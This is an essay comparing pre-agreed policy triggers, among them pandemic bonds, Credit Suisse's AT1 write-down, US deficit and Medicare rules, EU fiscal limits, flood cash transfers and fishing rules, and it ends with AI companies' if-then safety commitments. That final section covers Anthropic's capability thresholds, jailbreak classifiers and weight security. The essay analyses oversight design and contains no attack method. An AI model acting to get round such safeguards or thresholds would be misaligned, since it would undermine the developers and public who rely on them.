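During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, governments and aid agencies took months to raise money. The World Bank therefore set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, and in 2017 it sold bonds to partly fund it. Investors received high interest and agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. As the Center for Global Development points out, the facility's brochure promised payment "within days of an outbreak".

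The conditions allowed nothing so quick. Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) lists the ones that applied to Covid-19:

- More than 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Developing countries had more than 250 cases and at least 250 deaths.
- The disease had reached at least two countries, with at least 20 deaths.
- At least 20% of the cases were confirmed.
- Cases in developing countries were growing at an increasing rate.

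The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only if an outbreak met every condition, much as the Fed had to wait for both employment and inflation to meet its conditions before raising rates. Between 2018 and 2020, Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Only a few people died of it in neighboring Uganda, so the outbreak never met the condition on spread between countries, and the bonds paid nothing. Insurers call this basis risk, the danger that an index won't move with the losses it is meant to track.

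Covid-19 did eventually meet the conditions:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Official start of the outbreak |
| March 11, 2020 | The World Health Organization calls it a pandemic |
| April 9 | AIR Worldwide, the firm that checks the conditions, finds that growth is too slow |
| April 17 | AIR Worldwide confirms that the outbreak has met every condition |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached the recipient countries |

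By the time Gulf Times reported the first decision, the disease had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. According to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*, the second decision was that the conditions had been met on March 31, when the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the global total. The World Bank (2020) puts the payout at $195.84 million. More than 60 countries shared it, an average of about $3 million each.

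The 12-week wait did the most damage. If cases double every week, an outbreak grows 4,096-fold in 12 weeks, and money that could have paid for containing it at the start will cover only a small part of the treatment. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) criticised the facility for releasing money only after a disease had caused a set number of cases and deaths.

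Two other conditions measured something besides the disease. A country with few laboratories will report few confirmed cases however many people are ill. The bonds also required the outbreak's growth to be accelerating, so a country that slowed its outbreak early made a payout less likely. The terms were also hard to understand. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* needed three rounds of corrections and updates within a week in March 2020, some after clarifications from the World Bank.

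#### The price of investors' money

The usual defence is that investors would not have accepted easier terms at a price donors could afford. The bonds came in two classes, and Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the class with looser triggers carried a premium of 11.5% a year. Over the bonds' three-year life, that comes to 34.5% of the sum insured, paid whether or not a pandemic occurred. In purely financial terms, donors would have done better to put cash in a bank unless the chance of a payout was above about a third. Germany, Japan and Australia contributed about $205 million to the facility, and part of that money went on these premiums.

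This argument has some merit, because a 12-week wait excludes outbreaks that end quickly and so lowers investors' chance of losing their money. But donors could also have made the bonds cheaper by insuring a smaller sum. A 10% chance of losing $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $50 million each cost investors $10 million on average. In an epidemic, $50 million in February may well be worth more than $100 million in late April.

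The bonds could also have been tied to the World Health Organization's declarations of international emergencies. The WHO declared one for Covid-19 on January 30, 2020, 11 weeks before the bonds' conditions were confirmed to have been met, and had declared one for Ebola in Congo in July 2019. But it had also declared emergencies over polio and Zika, so investors would have wanted more interest on a bond with this trigger. They might also have objected to letting a committee under political pressure decide whether they lost their money. The facility set aside some cash that a steering committee could release for outbreaks that didn't meet the bonds' criteria, which suggests that its designers expected the bonds to miss some.

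The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues that similar bonds have worked well elsewhere, notably for earthquakes in Peru and Mexico. But earthquakes are much easier to insure this way, because instruments record their strength and location within minutes, whereas health workers have to find, test and count the victims of an epidemic while it spreads.

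### Credit Suisse's bonds

Credit Suisse's bonds had a numerical trigger and a discretionary one, and the Swiss regulator used the discretionary one while the bank was still above the numerical threshold. The bonds were Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which banks sell so that investors will absorb losses if the bank gets into trouble. Some AT1 bonds turn into shares when this happens, but Credit Suisse's were written down to zero.

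Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023), a law firm's note written that week, explains the terms. Investors would lose everything if the bank's core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, fell below 7% of its risk-weighted assets, or 5.125% for some of the bonds. They would also lose everything in a "viability event", which would occur if the regulator, FINMA, judged a write-off necessary to prevent bankruptcy, or if the bank received extraordinary public support and FINMA judged that the bank would have failed without it.

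In March 2023, as customers withdrew their money from Credit Suisse, the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. On March 19 the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. FINMA (2023) based the order on the bank's emergency loans backed by a government guarantee, which it counted as extraordinary support, and on a government emergency ordinance that authorised the write-off. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, kept part of theirs.

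About 3,000 bondholders went to court, and in October 2025 they won the first of about 360 cases, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The court found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public loans had given it cash without affecting its capital. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the court reasoned that a write-off can improve a bank's capital but doesn't bring in any cash, so it was not necessary to prevent this bankruptcy. The court also noted an email that Credit Suisse had sent at 4:24 that afternoon, saying that the bonds' terms did not allow a write-off. It found the emergency ordinance unconstitutional in several respects, but did not yet decide whether investors should get their bonds back.

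FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in late October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). The Supreme Court had just overruled the same lower court in a related dispute, finding that it had read the law too narrowly, and upheld the government's decision to cancel the bonuses of senior Credit Suisse managers (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). That gives FINMA some reason for hope, but the bonus ruling doesn't settle the bond case, which also depends on the wording of the bonds.

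The numerical trigger would have been useless here, because Credit Suisse's customers lost confidence in the bank before it ran out of capital. Slaughter and May note that many banks would stop being viable before their capital ratio fell to the threshold. It was therefore sensible to add a second, discretionary trigger, and FINMA was able to use it in a day. But more than three years later, FINMA and the bondholders were still disputing what the clause covered. Much of that dispute could have been avoided if the terms had stated whether emergency loans alone counted as extraordinary support. The question was foreseeable, because banks in trouble usually need cash first.

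### Money before the flood

Aid agencies usually send money after a disaster. When severe floods struck Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the United Nations' emergency fund reached households 100 days after the water peaked. In 2020 the World Food Programme tried paying before the peak, along the Jamuna River. It agreed in advance on a trigger, a plan and a source of money. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe a trigger with two stages:

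| | Readiness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | More than a 50% chance that the river's flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days | A forecast water level 0.85 metres above the official danger level |
| Warning time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Date met in 2020 | July 4 | July 11 |
| Response | Phone households to check their details | Send the money |

Payments began on July 14, three days before the predicted peak at the main measuring station, and more than half of the households received their money that day. The programme reached 23,434 households, or about 145,000 people, and gave each household 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks' food. It was the fastest transfer in the emergency fund's history, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. Staff fitted the response into the lead time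 by doing the slow work in the week between the two stages.

Because the World Food Programme acted quickly, it had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, and households without a working bKash account got nothing. It reached 38,000 households by phone and paid about 62% of them.

This exclusion gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households on the payment list and 2,235 excluded ones by phone, 10 to 12 weeks after the flood. In the households on the list, children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before the survey, and life satisfaction was 18.7% higher. In a smaller survey in December, households that had been sent money were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also been more likely to move people and animals to safety and to buy food beforehand, and they lost fewer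 assets.

The evaluation was not randomised. The paid households were slightly better educated, and nobody had measured either group's income or assets before the flood. A family that keeps its mobile account in order may also be better at preparing for floods, although almost all the households had access to some digital wallet. On the other hand, 12% of the excluded households said they had received the transfer and 8% of those on the payment list said they hadn't, which would make the measured effects too small.

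The main comparison is between early money and no money, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. If the money caused the extra preparation, some of the benefit must have come from paying early, because cash that arrives 100 days later can't pay for moving a cow before the flood. The payment may also have served as a warning, since only 60% of the excluded households said they had received a warning.

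The Bangladesh Red Crescent made payments of the same size to nearly 3,800 households before the same flood, according to Kovalevski's *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households* (2023). Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* reports several positive effects and some unexpected results from that programme. Both evaluations cover one flood season on one river, so they are weak evidence for anticipatory aid in general.

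#### False alarms

The 2020 flood came as forecast, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the trigger would fire without a flood. The readiness stage has a 50% threshold, so if the forecasts are well calibrated, at most about half of its alerts will be false, and fewer if the forecast probability is usually well above 50%. A false readiness alert would lead to some unnecessary phone calls, while a false activation on the scale of 2020 would cost about $1.2 million in transfers.

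That money would not be wasted, because the recipients are very poor in any season. Suppose a dollar does 3 units of good just before a flood, 1.5 some months after one and 1 in an ordinary month. If the agency pays on a forecast with probability p, it does 3p + (1 − p) units of good per dollar. If it waits, it does 1.5 units, either after this flood or after a later one. Paying early is better when

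3p + (1 − p) > 1.5, so p > 0.25.

The values are invented, but the cutoff will be low whenever money is much more useful early than late and money sent on a false alarm still helps someone. Bank supervisors face a harder choice, because closing a sound bank on a mistaken forecast does lasting damage. Early signs such as bad loans could still justify an extra inspection or a halt to dividends.

### Prevention needs the earlier indicator

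Outcome indicators can work when a trigger pays for relief, as with the earthquake bonds in Peru and Mexico, which pay only after an earthquake. Prompt corrective action and the pandemic bonds were supposed to limit losses that were still growing, but their indicators moved only after much of the loss had occurred, too late to prevent it.

A leading indicator is useful for prevention only if someone has checked that it predicts the harm. Hydrologists can compare each forecast of the Jamuna with the level the river reaches a few days later, and GAO could compare bad loans with hundreds of bank failures. A rule that waited for AI to cause deaths would fire too late, as the pandemic bonds did. Capability tests could give an earlier warning, but there is no comparable record yet of how well they predict harm.

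## Triggers that were met but not obeyed

When an outbreak finally met the pandemic bonds' conditions, the investors could not stop the payout, because the World Bank already held their money. But governments that write triggers for themselves can reinterpret, change or ignore the rule once it works against them, a problem known as time inconsistency.

### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets

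In 1985 the US federal deficit was above $200 billion, and Congress and President Reagan could not agree on how to reduce it, so they agreed on a trigger instead. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set yearly deficit targets that fell from $171.9 billion to zero by fiscal 1991. If the forecast deficit was above the target (by more than $10 billion in most years), the president had to order automatic cuts, called a sequester, to remove the whole excess. Half the cuts had to come from defence and half from other programmes, but Social Security, Medicaid and many others were exempt.

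Senator Phil Gramm later said that the aim was to have "the threat of the sequester force compromise and action", never to make the cuts (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*, 2011). The table combines the history of each sequester in the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* with the actual deficits in Lutz and Follette's *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?* (2012). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

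| Fiscal year | Original target | Revised target (1987) | Forecast deficit | Actual deficit | Cuts ordered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 220.5 | 221 | 11.7 (the legal maximum) | Kept |
| 1987 | 144 | | 151 | 150 | None | |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164 | 155 | 20.0 | Cancelled after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | 153 | None | |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 221 | 16.1 | Reduced to 4.55 |
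| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 147.3 | 269 | More than 80 | Rescinded |

In 1987 and 1989, deficit forecasts came in just under the level that would have triggered cuts, by $3 billion and $0.5 billion. The trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, using economic assumptions fixed in August, so nothing happened if the deficit later turned out larger. Officials could also delay a payment until after the count, or sell government property and book the proceeds as savings. According to *Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach, 2008), Robert Reischauer, who then ran the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that half of the deficit reduction in this period came from such one-time measures.

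The forecaster also had an interest in the result. The Act originally assigned the final estimate to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer removable by Congress could not compel the president to act, so in 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's own budget office. The 1987 law also relaxed the targets and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

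Fiscal 1990 shows how weak the indicator had become. The budget office's October deficit forecast was $6.1 billion over the trigger level, and President George H. W. Bush ordered the cuts. In December Congress reduced them by about two-thirds, in a package that was supposed to bring the forecast below the trigger level. A few weeks later the budget office raised its forecast to $122 billion, and the deficit reached $220 billion.

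The administration's plan for fiscal 1991 showed a deficit of $61 billion, just inside the target. The Congressional Budget Office put it at $131 billion, and most of the difference came from technical assumptions, chiefly about the cost of repaying depositors at failed banks and savings and loans. By October the president's budget office had given up its own figure. Its new forecast required cuts of 34.7% in defence and 31.6% in other non-exempt programmes. The Los Angeles Times (1990) had already reported that analysts said Congress could abandon the targets. Congress suspended the cuts, then on November 5 rescinded them and replaced the system as part of a plan to save about $500 billion over five years.

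#### Did the threat work anyway?

Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992) estimate in *The influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989* that the Act had held spending down by $59 billion by fiscal 1989. Spending was restrained in programmes exposed to the threatened cuts, while exempt programmes grew faster if anything. That is what one would expect if the threat gave only the exposed agencies and their supporters a reason to make a deal. The cancelled cuts of fiscal 1988 also fit this account. Congress restored the $20 billion only after passing laws that budget analysts expected to save $34 billion that year, which is how Gramm said the threat was meant to work.

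Lutz and Follette are not convinced that the Act itself reduced spending. Non-defence spending fell in 1986 and 1987 but then kept pace with the economy, just when the tightening targets should have restrained it most. Defence spending fell, but easing international tensions could explain that. They suspect that a growing dislike of deficits produced both the Act and whatever savings followed. Auerbach finds tentative evidence that budget rules affected spending, and explains how a rule could do so even though a simple majority can repeal it. Each legislator may want both a low deficit and more money for favourite programmes. If the total is fixed, more for one programme means less for another, and much of the lobbying cancels out.

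I would not try to settle that dispute from six budgets, and neither side can show what Congress would have done without the Act.

But the size of the cuts mattered. Congress accepted cuts of 4% to 5% in 1986. Few people could have believed that it would cut a third of the defence budget, so the threat of cuts was least credible when the deficit was largest.

The 1990 replacement limited Congress's decisions rather than the deficit itself, so a recession or a bad forecast no longer put legislators in breach. It capped the spending that Congress votes each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. These rules held until the budget moved into surplus in 1998 and Congress wanted to spend the money. Congress then classed ordinary spending as "emergency" spending, which was exempt, and in December 2000 it passed a law resetting a $10.5 billion overrun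 to zero. Auerbach concludes that such rules stop working once they differ too much from the policy most legislators want. A company's promise about its own AI models has the same weakness because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

State governments obey their budget rules much more reliably. Every state except Vermont has a legal requirement to balance its budget, and Lutz and Follette find that these rules affect what states spend and borrow. They think this is mainly because many of the rules are in state constitutions, which legislatures can't easily change. The drawback is that states tend to cut spending in recessions, when spending would help the economy most.

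### The Medicare funding warning

A 2003 law created a trigger for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Payroll taxes, premiums and some smaller sources pay for part of Medicare, and the government covers most of the rest from general revenue. Each year Medicare's trustees must say whether the general-revenue share will exceed 45% of spending in that fiscal year or any of the next six. If they say yes two years in a row, they issue a funding warning. The president then has to propose legislation within 15 days of submitting the next budget. Congress has to consider it under a fast procedure but doesn't have to pass it, and the warning doesn't lead to automatic cuts.

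The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). The Medicare Trustees' *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026) contains the ninth in a row since 2018, bringing the total to 16. Presidents have answered one of them, when George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal in February 2008. That July the House voted to switch off the fast procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next Congress. AARP's *Medicare Trust Fund Still Faces Shortfall in 7 Years, 2026 Report Says* (2026) notes that no president has submitted such a proposal in more than a decade.

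The Bush and Obama administrations both argued that Congress can't order the president to recommend legislation, because the Constitution leaves it to the president to recommend the measures he judges "necessary and expedient". The Congressional Research Service doubts this argument, because the 2003 law lets the president decide what the proposal contains. The legal question has hardly mattered, though, because no president has faced noticeable consequences for ignoring the requirement.

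The indicator is also a poor one. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with estimates for 2012, when Medicare was expected to cost $585.0 billion and to have $289.3 billion in dedicated income. General revenue therefore made up

(585.0 − 289.3) / 585.0 = 50.5%.

To get down to 45%, the government could have done any of the following:

| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Raise payroll taxes or premiums | $32.5 billion |
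| Cut spending on hospital care (Part A) | $59.0 billion |
| Cut spending on doctors and outpatient care (Part B) | $108.2 billion |

Payroll taxes pay for hospital care through a separate fund, so raising them would have ended the warnings without reducing the general revenue that Medicare used. Cutting Part B would have saved general revenue directly, but ending the warnings this way required by far the largest change, because cutting Part B also reduces the premiums that count as dedicated income. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2008) objected that the limit ruled out some reasonable ways of financing Medicare. A president could therefore dismiss the 45% figure as arbitrary, whether or not that was the real reason for ignoring it.

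### Europe's 3% limit

Countries in the European Union are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, the European Commission monitors the deficits and recommends action, but the countries' finance ministers decide whether to take it. Countries that use the euro can ultimately be fined.

Germany and France both broke the limit. The Commission opened the procedure with reports on Germany in November 2002 and France in April 2003, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. By November 2003 neither had corrected its deficit. The Commission asked ministers to threaten penalties unless both countries cut their deficits by at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and got below 3% by 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*. The proposal failed to win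 a majority on November 25. Ministers instead put the procedure on hold and adopted softer recommendations of their own. Germany and France could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own, and several of the remaining ministers could expect to need similar leniency later.

The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned that the decision to put the procedure on hold carried "serious dangers". The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the decision but held that the Commission could not challenge the ministers' failure to adopt its recommendations. Ministers could therefore still decline to take the next step, but they could not invent a substitute for the procedure. DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) reported that a spokesman for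 the German finance ministry welcomed the ruling and said there was "no automatism" in the procedure.

In 2011 the EU tried to make fines for breaking its deficit rules more automatic. Under the new voting rules, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had both missed their deficit targets, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The new rules had made fines harder for ministers to block, but they gave the Commission no new reason to recommend them.

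### Plans that promise to adapt

US environmental agencies often approve a dam, a gas field or a logging plan before they know how it will affect wildlife. They promise to monitor the effects and adjust, an approach called adaptive management. Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz argued in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) that such plans are more accountable if they include triggers. Many plans don't specify what the agency must do when a trigger is met. The project then goes ahead at once, while protecting wildlife depends on a later decision that the agency may never make.

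In California, pumps that supply water to farms and cities were killing delta smelt, a small threatened fish. Under the federal plan to protect the smelt, when a trigger value was reached, a group of biologists had to meet and consider recommending changes such as slower pumping. Managers could reject the advice. In 2007 a federal judge found the plan unlawful because it required meetings and recommendations but did not require anyone to protect the fish.

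Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl reviewed federal court opinions up to the start of 2015 in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (2016). Courts faulted agencies' plans for unclear objectives, missing thresholds and thresholds with no defined action attached, among other things. Judges threw out some of these plans, but US law gives agencies wide discretion, so a court can't always insist on a firm response. Much depends on the statute. The Endangered Species Act restricts what agencies may do, whereas the National Environmental Policy Act requires them only to study and disclose the effects. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an adaptive plan for a Wyoming gas field under the second law.

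### Fishing limits that follow the stock

Fisheries managers have triggers that they use every year. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of the size of a fish stock into a limit on the catch. For Pacific sardines off the US west coast, the rule in the early 2010s was

catch limit = (estimated stock − 150,000 tonnes) × 0.15 × 0.87.

The first 150,000 tonnes are a reserve that the main fishery may not touch. The 0.15 is the share of the remainder that boats may take, which can vary with sea temperature, and 0.87 is the share of the stock assumed to be in US waters. As the stock shrank, the rule gave these limits:

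| Season | Estimated stock (tonnes) | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 660,000 | 66,500 |
| 2014–15 | 370,000 | 28,600 |
| 2015–16 | 97,000 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, the stock fell by 44% and the catch limit by 57%, so the rule reduced the share of the stock that boats could catch. In 2015 managers closed the main fishery, as the formula required. Nobody had to make a new case for closing it, and boat owners had known for years that the fishery would close if the stock fell below 150,000 tonnes.

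The wider evidence is encouraging. The US fisheries service counted 50 stocks that recovered between 2000 and the end of 2023. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) found that scientifically assessed stocks worldwide, which supply about half of the reported catch, were increasing on average. In regions with less developed management, boats took fish at about three times the rate and stocks were about half as abundant. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the formulas, because countries that assess their fish also tend to be richer and to police their waters better.

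Legal force partly explains the compliance. Regional councils, which include people from the fishing industry, propose the US catch limits, but since 2006 the law has forbidden them to exceed the level their scientific advisers recommend. Courts can enforce numerical limits like these more easily than a promise to adapt. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a limit for summer flounder because the government's own analysis found that it had only an 18% chance of meeting the conservation target. The court required at least an even chance, and the stock had recovered by 2011.

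Applying a rule every year also makes it more likely to be followed. The formula for a fishing limit lowers it after a bad year and raises it after a good one, usually by a moderate amount, so fishers have some reason to defend the rule. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings offered nobody a comparable reward, and by 1990 the required cuts had grown to a third of the affected budgets. Another explanation is that fisheries managers restrict other people's catch, whereas Congress and the European finance ministers were supposed to restrict themselves.

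Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee a recovery. The sardine stock kept falling after the closure, the government declared it overfished in 2019, and the main fishery was still closed in 2024. Sardine numbers rise and fall with ocean conditions even without fishing, but critics had argued that the formula allowed too much fishing while the stock was already declining.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland failed more completely. Canada's policy was to take roughly a fifth of the stock each year, but in the 1980s its scientists badly overestimated how many cod there were, so the limits were too high. When they corrected the estimate, the policy implied cutting the limit for 1989 by more than half, from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. With accurate estimates, this should have been a series of small cuts over several years. Ministers, who made the final decision, were worried about jobs in coastal towns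 and unwilling to make such a large cut, so they set the limit at 235,000 tonnes. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because the stock had collapsed.

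## If-then safety commitments by AI companies

An AI company that writes a trigger for its own models is in much the same position as Congress in 1985. The company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, announces the results and pays for the response.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the usual form of these promises: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. The delay is the part that is hardest on the developer, but without it, a developer could release a model before its safeguards were ready and add them later.

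Karnofsky developed the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with the evaluation group METR, and Anthropic adopted it that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 safeguards were stricter than ASL-2 safeguards and meant for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not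 to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

### Choosing a tripwire

Karnofsky calls the capability in an if-then commitment a tripwire. The first companies to publish tripwires didn't explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests five criteria:

1. There is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the capability would lead to harm.
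2. Reducing the risk to a low level might take difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

The second criterion excludes risks that a developer can remove cheaply. The developer should remove those as soon as they seem plausible, just as the official in the earlier example should buy her $4 million safeguard without waiting for a trigger. The third criterion excludes harms that society would contain by itself. For example, if criminals began to use AI for large-scale fraud, banks would probably spend more on detection after the first cases, before the losses became enormous.

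The fifth criterion is a loosely dated forecast. Karnofsky mostly considers what would happen if a model had the skills of a human expert and anyone could run many copies of it, and leaves out more speculative abilities. Keeping the list of tripwires short still requires a rough idea of when capabilities will arrive, even though if-then commitments are meant to avoid arguments about dates.

To meet the fourth criterion, Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers can then design cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires, and a model that fails those would presumably fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it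 to be safe, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability.

He ends up with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state programme to make far more damaging weapons of this kind
- greatly improving such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
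- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

Karnofsky offered the list as a sketch and conceded that nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of the six. Companies had therefore made their promises before anyone had publicly worked out the conditional forecasts behind them. He defends this by arguing that waiting for that research would have taken years, during which companies would have kept building more capable models.

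### Help with biological weapons

Companies have the most experience with the first tripwire on the list. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and the threat model is that an AI model could advise people who lack it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

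Exam questions are the cheapest test, and laboratory trials are the most convincing. Karnofsky suggests an experiment between the two that needs no AI. Some novices attempt a laboratory task with help over Slack from a human expert, who stands in for a future model, while others attempt it alone. The experiment doesn't measure what existing models can do, but it shows which steps novices find hardest, and testers can turn the expert's answers into quick questions for real models. It also checks the threat model, because if novices do no better with the expert's help, they probably won't do much better with an AI of the same ability.

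A developer whose model might cross the threshold has to stop users from jailbreaking the model and terrorists from stealing its weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It limits how fast data can leave its network, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are so large.

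#### The threshold in practice

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it hadn't shown that its models could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the models had passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety policy and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the threshold for added safeguards, rather than rely on tests specified in advance. Models would therefore get those safeguards if they were in the grey zone, where evidence can no longer show that the risk is low and does not yet show that it is high.

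They have been in the grey zone ever since. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised laboratory trial. Anthropic called the trial's results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. The description fits the Active Site trial, which found no measurable benefit from the models of mid-2025 but was too small to rule out a modest one. That result gives Anthropic little reason to remove its safeguards and won't persuade a sceptical rival to add any.

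Even so, this is probably the best example of an if-then commitment working. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. Its researchers worked on classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners who offered the models elsewhere to follow the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, but it helped that everyone knew the company had publicly announced the goal and that its leaders supported it.

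He is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to spend more on protecting its weights, which may have drawn effort away from duller precautions that would help against many kinds of attack. He also isn't certain that preventing jailbreaks on this one subject was worth the effort. This is an insider's opinion about what would have happened without the policy, but it has some outside support because other companies have since added similar classifiers.

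Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, in the month when it had to meet it. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were much more likely to get access through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees in a position to commit it. That may well be right, but the timing counts against the policy, because outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company relaxes a standard just as it falls due.

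### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain cases that depend on its rivals |
| Strictest safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own targets | Whatever would keep the risk acceptable | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic may change |
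| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological weapons. The changes mattered mostly for future models, which might need safeguards that no company could provide.

Karnofsky led the rewrite. He has a personal stake in the company because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He gives four main reasons for the change.

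The grey zone was much wider than he had expected. In 2023 he had imagined a single line that models would cross early enough for serious harm to be prevented, with evidence clear enough to win support for worldwide action. In practice, Anthropic could spend years unable to show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. He thinks most people would see a pause during that time as a false alarm.

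The policy also put pressure on the people who judged the models. If they found that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic might have to stop development, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were below the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

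Anthropic could not yet provide the safeguards for the next levels. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause that might last for years. The team could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

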